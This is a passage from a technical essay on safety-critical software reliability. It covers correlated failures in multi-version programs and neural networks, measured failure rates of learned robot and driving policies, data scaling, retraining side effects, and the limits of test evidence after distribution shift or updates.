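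A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, gave stronger support to Knight and Leveson's result. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, was in the group that analysed the results, and that group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The evidence still comes from small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

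### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why with a model of all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x, so harder inputs have a higher θ(x).

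Suppose there are two classes of input:

| Class | Share of inputs | Share of programs that fail (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 |
| Hard | 1% | 10% |

If 1% of inputs are hard, and a randomly chosen program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never on other inputs, it fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate under independence. Once the first program has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

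In general, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is implausible for any real problem. The result is an average over many pairs, so a particular pair may do better. Two programs could even fail on entirely different inputs, but their developers would have to show that they do.

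With three voted versions, the system in the example fails on 2.8 inputs in 10,000. That makes it 3.6 times as reliable as a single version, but it would be more than 300 times as reliable if the versions failed independently. Adding versions would reduce the failure rate in this example, but it does not always do so. If more than half of all programs fail on some class of input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on that class, because the faulty versions outvote the correct ones. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a system needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas it would have needed only five if the versions had failed independently.

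Engineers can try to make different inputs hard for different teams, for example by requiring different programming languages or methods. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an extension of the model that gives each method its own θ. The probability that both versions fail is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two θ values. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions can fail together less often than independence predicts. Nobody can measure θ for a new project, though, because that would take many programs written for the same task.

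### What diversity still gains

Voting can greatly reduce the failure rate even when failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for groups of three, a factor of about 17. In the NASA experiment it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. But these are averages, and a developer who builds one system may not get this improvement. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

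Redundancy can help even when the programs are identical, if small timing differences put them in different states. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software.

Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in requirements. Most failures of flight software seem to come from requirements, so losing that communication is a serious drawback. Diversity also would not have helped with MCAS, since three teams that correctly implemented its requirements would all have written programs that pushed the nose down.

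### When AI agents write the versions

The cost of extra programming teams used to limit multi-version programming, but AI coding agents can now write many versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

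Using different programming languages did little to keep programs from failing together. According to Shape of Code, of the 429 inputs that caused any coincident failures, at least two Pascal programs failed on 426, at least two Python programs on 424 and at least two Rust programs on 424. Two or more programs in every language must therefore have failed on at least 416 of these inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had seen no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their experiment.

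Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, a threefold improvement compared with 17-fold in 1986. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures at all. For any one group, however, a million inputs without failure shows only that its failure probability is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence.

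The choice of measure can make such results look better or worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses *redundancy effectiveness*, the reliability gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. A similar calculation for the two-class example gives 72%. But a safety claim depends on how often the voted system fails compared with what independence predicts, and in that example it fails 93 times as often.

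### Separately trained networks

Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies to neural networks, because it requires only a population of possible versions. Here the versions are all the networks that a training procedure could produce from different random starting weights. If most of them have difficulty recognising a pedestrian in low sun, any two of them will tend to miss the same pedestrian.

Researchers have measured shared errors most extensively in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random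 choice. Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities.

This matters for voting because two networks that make the same mistake can outvote a third that is right, whereas different mistakes at least reveal that something is wrong. But the 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, and doesn't measure how often that happens. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave almost identical answers throughout, and both were wrong on about 22% of the questions. If two models with that error rate failed independently, both would be wrong on about 5%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but the models' answers are so similar that a hidden one seems likely.

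*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. Part of the correlation must have another source, because even excellent forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

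Answering questions is also very different from controlling a vehicle, and the work closest to control concerns perception. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined detectors for a simulated car, using different networks or images from different cameras. They measured the share of detections that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. The reliability of the combined system must lie between these two shares, and the voting rule determines where. Suppose a scene contains a person whom both of two detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. The shares are then two-thirds and one-third. The system will miss the dog under any voting rule. Accepting anything that either detector reports keeps the bicycle but also every false alarm, while requiring agreement loses the bicycle.

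Weighted voting has the same limitation. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines three classifiers this way. Weights can let one trusted network overrule the other two, but they can't produce the right answer when all three misread a sign.

Different causes of shared errors suggest different remedies. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, a new architecture trained on the same data may not recognise one either, so the developers need different data. A different architecture may help when the networks process the same information badly. When the input is poor, as when a camera faces the sun, another camera angle or a different kind of sensor is more promising than another network. Combining controllers that output continuous actions is also difficult, because averaging safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If one network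 steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both may be safe, but the average of their commands leads straight into it.

### How much correlation a voting claim can tolerate

Let p be the probability that each network fails on an input, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two. A correlation of 0 means that two networks fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail together. From the definition of correlation,

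P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

For any ρ between 0 and 1, this is at least ρ × p. A majority vote among three fails whenever two of them fail, so it also fails with probability at least ρ × p. Voting therefore can't make the system more than 1/ρ times as reliable as a single network, however good the single network is. For networks that each fail once in a million inputs, the limits are:

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Failure probability of the voted system | Improvement over one network |
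|---|---|---|
| 0, with all three independent | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 330,000 times |
| 0.0001 | at least 10⁻¹⁰ | at most 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | at least 10⁻⁸ | at most 100 times |
| 0.1 | at least 10⁻⁷ | at most 10 times |
| 0.5 | at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ | at most twice |

A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most research, makes the system here at least 3,000 times more likely to fail than it would be if failures were independent. For the same reason, a monitor paired with a learned controller adds less protection if the two tend to fail on the same inputs.

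Developers can estimate ρ, the correlation between two networks' errors, when errors are frequent. Two networks that each misclassify 1% of 100,000 labelled images would both be wrong on about ten of them if their errors were independent, and on about 109 if ρ were 0.1. For networks that fail once in a million inputs, the same comparison would require trillions of labelled inputs, because independent networks would fail together only once in a trillion. Developers would have to assume that the ρ they measured for frequent errors also holds for rare ones, although the rare errors may come mainly from situations missing from all the networks' training data.

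## What counts as a defect in a learned policy, and how often do such policies err?

Engineers judge a conventional program partly by counting its defects. They can divide the count by the number of lines and use the total to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Almost nothing in a trained network can be counted as a defect, so engineers have to judge a learned policy mainly by how often it errs in trials.

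### Where is the mistake in a network?

Suppose the lane-keeping network with 41 weights steers the wrong way when the car is far to the right of the centre. The code that multiplies and adds the numbers is correct. No single weight is wrong, because each one affects the steering in many other situations, and many different changes to the weights would fix the error. An engineer could call this one defect or count a separate defect for every input that triggers it.

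Much the same code can run a network with 41 weights or four billion, so errors per line of code is not a useful measure for a learned policy. Dividing errors by the number of weights instead would make a network look better just for being larger.

Engineers can still trace some misbehaviour to a specific mistake. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025) evaluated robot policies at the Toyota Research Institute. After the trials, the researchers found that their training code had rescaled some data with figures meant for another dataset. This was an ordinary programming error, although the faulty code never ran on a robot. Correcting it made little difference in normal simulated conditions but improved performance when the lighting and surfaces were unfamiliar.

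Another mistake was in the data. In some demonstrations the robot barely moved at first, because the operator was slow or the recording began before the control screen had loaded. Networks trained on these recordings had trouble starting. With one of them, the robot never left its initial position in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

Many errors arise instead because training fits the weights to a limited set of examples, and the fit is imperfect between and beyond them. Often there is no complete specification to check the result against. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that certification assumes a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. Nobody can write one for an automatic emergency brake that must recognise every kind of obstacle on any road. They call the difference between intended and specified behaviour a *semantic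 gap*. The training examples fill part of this gap by serving as an informal requirement. If they leave out some kind of obstacle, a requirement is missing, but no reviewer can find the omission by reading a document.

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate depends on N, the number of defects at the start, and a network has no such number. The network's failure rate is still well defined as long as someone can judge which actions are failures.

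### A fully covered network that steers off the road

An even smaller network shows why structural coverage is uninformative here. Let x be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, with negative values to the left. Three units compute the larger of zero and x, the larger of zero and −x, and the larger of zero and x − 1.5. The steering angle in degrees, positive to the right, is

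−2 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 10 × unit 3.

The first two units steer the car back towards the centre by two degrees per metre, as intended. Training left unit 3 with a harmful weight, perhaps because the examples included no car more than 1.6 metres from the centre.

| Distance x (metres) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Steering angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 (right, correct) |
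| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 (left, correct) |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −2.2 (left, correct) |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 (right, wrong) |

Once the car is more than about 1.9 metres to the right, the network steers it further off the road. Yet the test at x = −1 alone gives full structural coverage under DO-178C. The code is a loop that compares each unit's sum with zero. In this test the sum is negative for unit 1 and positive for unit 2, so every statement runs and the comparison has both outcomes. Since the comparison contains only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC. A network with random weights would get the same coverage, provided one sum was positive and another negative.

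Researchers have therefore proposed coverage measures for the network itself. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviews 83 studies and identifies the completeness of testing as one of five themes. The simplest measure, *neuron coverage*, is the share of units that give a positive output in at least one test. A stricter one counts the combinations of active and inactive units. The first three tests in the table miss the fault even though they achieve full neuron coverage and include every combination that can occur except the one with no active units, which occurs only at x = 0.

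Testers could determine the whole function of a very small network with a few hundred tests. For each combination of active units, the output is a linear function of the inputs. In the lane-keeping network with 41 weights, these combinations divide the space of three inputs into at most 93 regions. Four well-placed tests determine a linear function of three inputs, so the network needs at most 372 tests. A policy that works from camera images has far too many regions to list.

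### Error rates in robot trials

Published failure rates for learned robot policies are high by the standards of safety-critical software. Barreiros and colleagues trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on individual tasks and ran 50 real trials of each task. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a mobile robot on 600 low-level actions and 60 complete tasks. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested agents in which a language model directs a robot, running each of 120 benchmark tasks ten times.

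| Policy | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, placing a kiwi fruit | 50 | 9 | 18% | 9–31% |
| Toyota, turning a mug upright | 50 | 6 | 12% | 5–24% |
| Mobile robot, single actions | 600 | 88 | 15% | 12–18% |
| Mobile robot, complete tasks | 60 | 13 | 22% | 12–34% |
| Agent using Gemini 4 Argon | 1,200 | 173 | 14% | 12–17% |
| Agent using Opus 5.5 | 1,200 | 206 | 17% | 15–19% |

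The limits assume independent trials, which is optimistic for the agents because they repeated each task ten times. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of task. Barreiros and colleagues made their tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success, because they wanted to compare policies. In *Foresight* (2026), real robots succeeded in 8% to 65% of attempts, with 40 to 44 attempts per task.

The measured failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. The Toyota robot turned the mug upright in 88% of real trials, but its operators let it retry after mistakes. When the researchers applied the time limit from their simulations to the same trials, the success rate fell to 50%.

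Judging the outcome is another source of error. Second reviewers at Toyota checked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those. Scoring with this much disagreement could not confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000. For the language-model agents, the benchmark caused about two-thirds of the recorded failures. Without those trials, the failure rates fall to about 5% with Gemini and 7% with Opus. These rates still include some failures of the online services that ran the models.

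A single run of each task can also hide inconsistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave two OpenAI models 25 solvable problems three times each. The models' first-run scores were too close to separate statistically, but GPT-6-Astra solved every problem in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of the 25 in all three. If Sol's errors were random and equally likely on every problem, that result would correspond to about 86% accuracy per run. Astra's perfect record covers only 25 different problems, so the 95% upper limit on the share of problems it would fail is about 11%.

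### Error rates of driving planners

A driving planner chooses a car's path from information about the road and traffic. The planner in *VeriDrive* (2026) had a no-collision score of 99.42 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark, but the other road users in that test do not react to the car. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), an existing planner, VAD, had 117 collisions on 220 simulated routes, or 8.19 per kilometre. Adding a layer that refined its plans reduced this to 97 collisions, or 5.62 per kilometre.

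The same experiments show that a planner can avoid collisions by making less progress. On 36 of the routes, the refined planner had ten collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the part that rewarded progress, it had two collisions but completed only 15. Collision counts should therefore be reported with a measure of useful driving.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a far lower rate for Gigaflow, a system that trains driving policies by letting them drive among copies of themselves. Gigaflow drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as colliding or leaving the road. At an average of 50 km/h, that would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ incidents per hour, slightly worse than the loosest band in IEC 61508 for continuous use.

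Gigaflow's test was easier in two ways. The simulator supplied the positions of vehicles and lanes, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images, and the same policy drove the surrounding traffic. An attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software produced weaker drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that planners trained among copies of themselves did worse in traffic that followed a different model, and that longer training alone did not close the gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow reduced this problem by varying the simulated drivers' goals during training.

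### One error every 17 minutes

A controller that acts continuously can err often even if its accuracy is high. At ten decisions a second, a policy that is right 99.99% of the time makes one error every 16.7 minutes on average. Its error rate of 10⁻⁴ per decision is 36 billion times Butler and Finelli's limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

This comparison would be fair only if every error caused a failure. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres is travelling at 72 km/h, and its policy turns the front wheels one degree too far. If the error lasts for one decision, a tenth of a second, the car moves about 1.3 centimetres sideways and the next decision can start to correct it. If it lasts for ten decisions, the car moves 100 times as far, about 1.3 metres, which is enough to leave a typical lane.

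The chance of a dangerous run of errors can't be calculated from a network's accuracy on single images. The view from a car changes little in a tenth of a second, so a network that misreads one camera image will probably misread the next. At an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per image, ten errors in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the errors were independent.

Robot trials show similar clustering. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a robot failed 14 of 22 attempts at a task with a cup, and all 14 failures occurred with one arrangement of the objects. The agent using Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in all ten trials of 76 of its 120 tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly, it would have done so on only about 25 tasks. Such clusters make some failures easier to find, but a policy will look much safer than it is if the test omits the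 arrangement in which it fails.

Feedback helps in some cases. The mobile robot in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* succeeded in 85.3% of its single actions. Without retries, it would complete only about 73% of tasks even if each needed just two such actions. It completed 78%, so it probably recovered from some of its errors.

Feedback can also make errors accumulate. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested a driving model at busy intersections in six-second runs. The model had learned from recorded traffic without experiencing the effects of its own actions. Its collision rate was 1.43% when it planned all six seconds at the start and 14.04% when it replanned every half-second. Each small error put the car in a position slightly unlike those in the recordings, and the next plan started from there. A version trained in a simulation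 that responded to its actions did better, but replanning still raised its collision rate from 1.31% to 5.81%.

### How much data does a lower error rate need?

In program A1, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next bug took about four times as long to appear. The failure rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to testing time, and cutting it by a factor of 100,000 takes about 100,000 times as much testing.

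Learned policies usually improve more slowly. Their error often falls as a power of the amount of training data, N:

error = k × N^(−a).

Here k is a constant and the exponent a determines how fast the error falls as data increases. To divide the error by R, developers must multiply the data by R^(1/a). If a is one half, a 100,000-fold reduction in error needs 100,000², or ten billion, times as much data.

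Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured this exponent for a simulated robot arm that learned from demonstrations. They trained policies on different amounts of data and fitted the formula to the failure rates. The last two columns below extend their results to larger improvements.

| Task | Exponent a | Data for a tenfold cut in failures | Data for a 100,000-fold cut |
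|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg, 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 24 times | 9 million times |
| Rolling a ball to a target of 200 mm radius | 0.50 | 100 times | 10 billion times |
| Stacking blocks, 10 mm half-width | 0.26 | 7,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁹ times |
| Inserting a peg, 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | 180,000 times | 2 × 10²⁶ times |

A developer who started with 1,000 one-minute demonstrations would need 19 million years to record ten billion times as many, one after another. The last column is a long extrapolation. Each measurement came from one training run and 300 trials, too few to observe very low failure rates. Xu and colleagues also averaged the three best results from each run, which makes the failure rates look lower than they are. The differences between tasks are more reliable. Reducing the clearance for the peg from 10 to 4 millimetres makes extra data far less useful. Better equipment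 can help where more data does not, and adding a camera to the robot's wrist improved its precision.

Driving studies find similar exponents, but often with an error floor that more data cannot remove. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained planners on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and compared their predicted paths with those of human drivers. The errors fell towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.4. Improving the smaller of two networks by a further 5% would need about 273,000 more hours of data, and on the fitted curve, unlimited data would improve it by less than 7%. The larger network matched the smaller one's error with about 3,000 hours of data, so the floor depends partly on the network.

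More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. When the same planners controlled a simulated car on a highway, their driving improved only up to 256 hours of training data, and the car still left the road about once per kilometre after that. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, gives more encouraging results. Failures in its 30-second simulated drives kept falling as a power of training compute, again towards a constant. These failures included causing a collision and driving much further or less far than a human driver had.

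The variety of data can matter as much as the amount. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained planners in simulation on different numbers of maps. Planners trained on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of test drives, and those trained on 10,000 maps in 3.2%. Between those two points, the collision rate fell roughly as the number of maps raised to the power −0.38. With 50,000 maps the rate was no better, at 3.8%, although the rate of all collisions, including those the planner did not cause, fell from 9.0% to 7.6%. For robot arms, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, found that training on more kinds of object helped, but with diminishing returns. Their best data-collection strategy reached about 85% success in cluttered scenes.

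### Why retraining may not remove a failure

Developers usually correct a network by adding the failed case to its training data and retraining it, which can make previously correct responses wrong.

The three-unit network shows how this happens. At x = 2 it steers one degree to the right, when it should steer four degrees to the left. If developers retrain only the output weights, a standard training step changes each weight in proportion to its unit's output, which is 2 for unit 1 and 0.5 for unit 3. The step therefore changes the correct weight four times as much as the harmful one. A step just large enough to correct the response at x = 2 has these effects:

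| Distance x (metres) | Intended angle (degrees) | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 2.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| 3.0 | −6.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 |

The retrained network passes the test it had failed. But it now steers more than twice as sharply as intended at one metre, and it still steers away from the centre at three metres. Developers reduce such side effects by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this protects the network's behaviour only in the kinds of situation the examples contain.

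Barreiros and colleagues also fixed one fault and introduced another. When they removed the motionless frames from the start of the demonstrations, their general policy began moving promptly but attempted the wrong task more often. In simulation, on six of 16 tasks it did significantly worse than a policy trained only for that task, up from three before the change.

Retraining on errors worked better in an early test where every answer could be checked precisely. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict whether a simulated system would reach an unsafe state. The best network for each of six systems was right on 99.25% to 99.98% of test cases. The researchers then searched for dangerous states that the networks had classified as safe and retrained the networks on these errors. They also adjusted the warning threshold,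 which reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. After this tuning, the highest rate of missed dangers among the six fell from 0.33% to 0.15%. This is useful, but it only slightly more than halves the rate, and few controllers come with a program that can calculate the right answer.

The same new training data can help one driving planner and not another. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on dangerous scenes not designed around either planner's weaknesses. In a simulation that responded to the car's actions, SparseDrive's collision rate fell to 19.1%, while DiffusionDrive's stayed at 38.8%. Scenes aimed at each planner's own weaknesses improved both. On a separate test that replayed recorded scenes without responding to the car, the untargeted scenes gave DiffusionDrive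 its lowest collision rate. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen data that did not reduce DiffusionDrive's collisions in the responsive simulation.

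## When does a test result stop being valid for a learned policy?

A driving planner can do well on recorded scenes and badly in a simulation that responds to its actions. A test result therefore applies only to conditions like those of the test. The formulas for failure-free testing assume that the system stays the same, the test inputs follow the operational profile, one trial does not affect the next, and testers recognise every failure. Conventional software meets all four assumptions only in simple cases, such as a reactor shutdown system, and each is harder to meet for a learned policy.

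### Inputs that differ from the tests

Ladkin and Littlewood show how a single difference between the test inputs and later ones can invalidate a result. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it outputs internal data and stops doing its normal job. Operating records usually omit this mode because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination by chance, the software will fail there, even though all its other inputs match the records.

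A change in the mix of familiar inputs can also matter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, divide inputs into types. If tᵢ is the share of inputs of type i, and qᵢ is the probability of failure on an input of that type, then

probability of failure = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on one in a million ordinary images and on one in 100 images with low sun. If 0.1% of images have low sun, it fails on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of all images. If the operator moves the cars to a place where 2% of images have low sun, the same network fails on 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ of them all, about 18 times as many. Engineers who know each qᵢ can recalculate the total, but they cannot account for types of image that the tests never included. If such types make up 0.1% of the images in use, the failure probability could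 be up to 0.001 higher than the test estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, as the reuse of Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5 showed. But programmers usually have a written range of permitted inputs, and their code can reject anything outside it. A network computes an answer for any image of the right size, and its training does not ensure that the answer is sensible when the image is unlike those it was trained on.

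The training data, the test data and the inputs in use can all have different distributions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that developers often collect equal amounts of training data for every category, however rare some categories are in practice. They also measured how the input distribution affected the error rate of a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. The network would misclassify about 0.30% of points if all parts of the square were equally likely, but 0.49% when each part was weighted by how often inputs fell there. The second rate was higher because both errors and inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes.

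Testers can allow for some differences between testing and use by making difficult inputs more common in the tests. Salako and colleagues show that the result is then pessimistic, as long as the inputs within each type are distributed as they are in use and the testers know which types are difficult. Testers of networks often don't know which types are difficult. A network can fail on an *adversarial example*, an image that differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly, and the two may look identical to a person.

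### A controller that affects its own inputs

When a lane-keeping network steers, it changes the car's position and therefore the next sensor readings, so its operational profile depends partly on the network itself. Recordings of a skilled driver contain few readings from the edge of the lane, but a network that drifts will receive many. Small errors accumulated this way in the driving model that collided more often when it replanned every half-second. Conventional controllers also affect their inputs, but for a simple steering rule, engineers can often calculate how the car will return to the centre from any position.

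Testers can avoid part of the problem by counting a whole journey as one trial. The route, the weather and the initial traffic do not depend on the policy, and the trial includes the policy's effects on later inputs. But a one-hour drive at ten decisions a second then counts as one trial instead of 36,000.

Treating the 36,000 decisions as separate trials would be wrong anyway, because consecutive images are so similar. Conventional software can also carry state over from one trial to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers. Even a restart therefore doesn't return it to a defined state.

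The assumption that tests are independent may be the easiest to relax. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can derive cautious limits from failure-free tests without it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers believe dependence between trials has a negligible effect when failures are very rare, but it calls for more studies.

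Simulators add another difference between tests and use, because rain may look different on camera and tyres may grip differently. A billion failure-free hours in a simulator therefore put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary, but say developers must justify its accuracy, cover enough scenarios and check it with real-world tests. Engineers can check individual parts fairly easily, for example by comparing simulated and real braking distances. But to confirm directly that a very low simulated failure rate also holds on the road, they would need the many hours of road testing that simulation was meant to replace.

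### Failures that nobody recognises

If observers miss a share m of all failures at random, a failure-free test has to be 1/(1 − m) times as long to support the same claim. If they miss 90% of failures, for example, the test has to be ten times as long. If an observer can never recognise a certain kind of failure, no amount of testing with that observer can put an upper limit on its rate.

Testers can compare the output of conventional software with a written requirement, although a wrong requirement will hide failures. For a learned policy, there is often no written answer to compare with. Human judges sometimes disagree, as Toyota's reviewers did, and a second network used to check the first may make the same mistakes. If testers count only collisions, a car that brakes too late for a pedestrian will pass if the pedestrian steps back in time.

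### What evidence survives an update?

Under IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues object that this discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The difficulty is deciding how much the old record should count after a change.

When engineers change hand-written code, they can list the affected functions and concentrate their tests there, but retraining a network can alter its response to almost any input. Retraining can also change which situations the policy gets into, and so its operational profile. A policy that keeps learning in use becomes a new system every time its weights change. Zhao and colleagues limit their method to networks with fixed weights.

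Some evidence doesn't depend on the weights. Tests of the sensors, the computer and the code that does the arithmetic remain valid, and so do estimates of how often it rains or how many pedestrians cross a road. Developers can also run the new network on the sensor data from old journeys. If it gives the same commands throughout a journey, that journey counts as a test of the new network too. But once a command differs, the car would have ended up in a slightly different place, so the new network might not have met the inputs in the rest of the recording. Journeys used for retraining don't count, because a network can fit its training data closely and still fail on other data.

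The developers often also have reason to believe the new version is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much that belief should add to confidence in the new version, assuming that the old and new systems do the same job in the same environment. Regulators already use similar reasoning. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

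Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old system's. If the old system's probability is known to be p, the worst case for the new one before any tests is

c × p + (1 − c) × 1.

With 90% confidence and p = 0.001, this is 0.1009, about 100 times the old system's figure. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse, in which case the calculation assumes it always fails.

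Tests quickly remove most of this doubt. The next table gives the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system, assuming the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | 90% confident that it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
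| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

No number of successful demands brings the figure below 0.001, because the assessor's beliefs allow the old system to be exactly at that limit and the new one to be no better. As in conservative Bayesian inference for a single system, this floor disappears if the assessor gives the old system some chance of having no faults. If that chance is 50% and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 10,000 successful demands reduce the figure to 0.000037.

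A claim of perfection would have to mean something weaker for a network. Zhao and colleagues divide a classifier's error into one part due to imperfect training, one due to the limits of its design, and one that no classifier could avoid because the right answer is uncertain. For example, two people may label the same blurred image differently. Developers can try to eliminate the errors due to training and design, but a network without them would still make the unavoidable ones.

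### Why a better system can be harder to test

Littlewood and colleagues proved that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new system if they start with the same beliefs about it as about the old one and then update them with the new tests. This can happen even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, which makes those starting beliefs seem cautious.

For example, an assessor might believe that the old system has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing on 1 in 100 demands. If the same beliefs apply to the new system, 1,000 failure-free demands practically rule out the second possibility, because a system that unreliable would pass the test only about 0.004% of the time. The expected probability of failure per demand falls to 4.8 × 10⁻⁸.

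Now suppose that the new system, if imperfect, fails only once in 1,000 demands. It is certainly no worse than the old one, but the improvement makes any remaining faults harder to detect, because an imperfect version would pass the test 37% of the time. After the same 1,000 successes, the new system's expected failure probability is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 800 times that of the old system.

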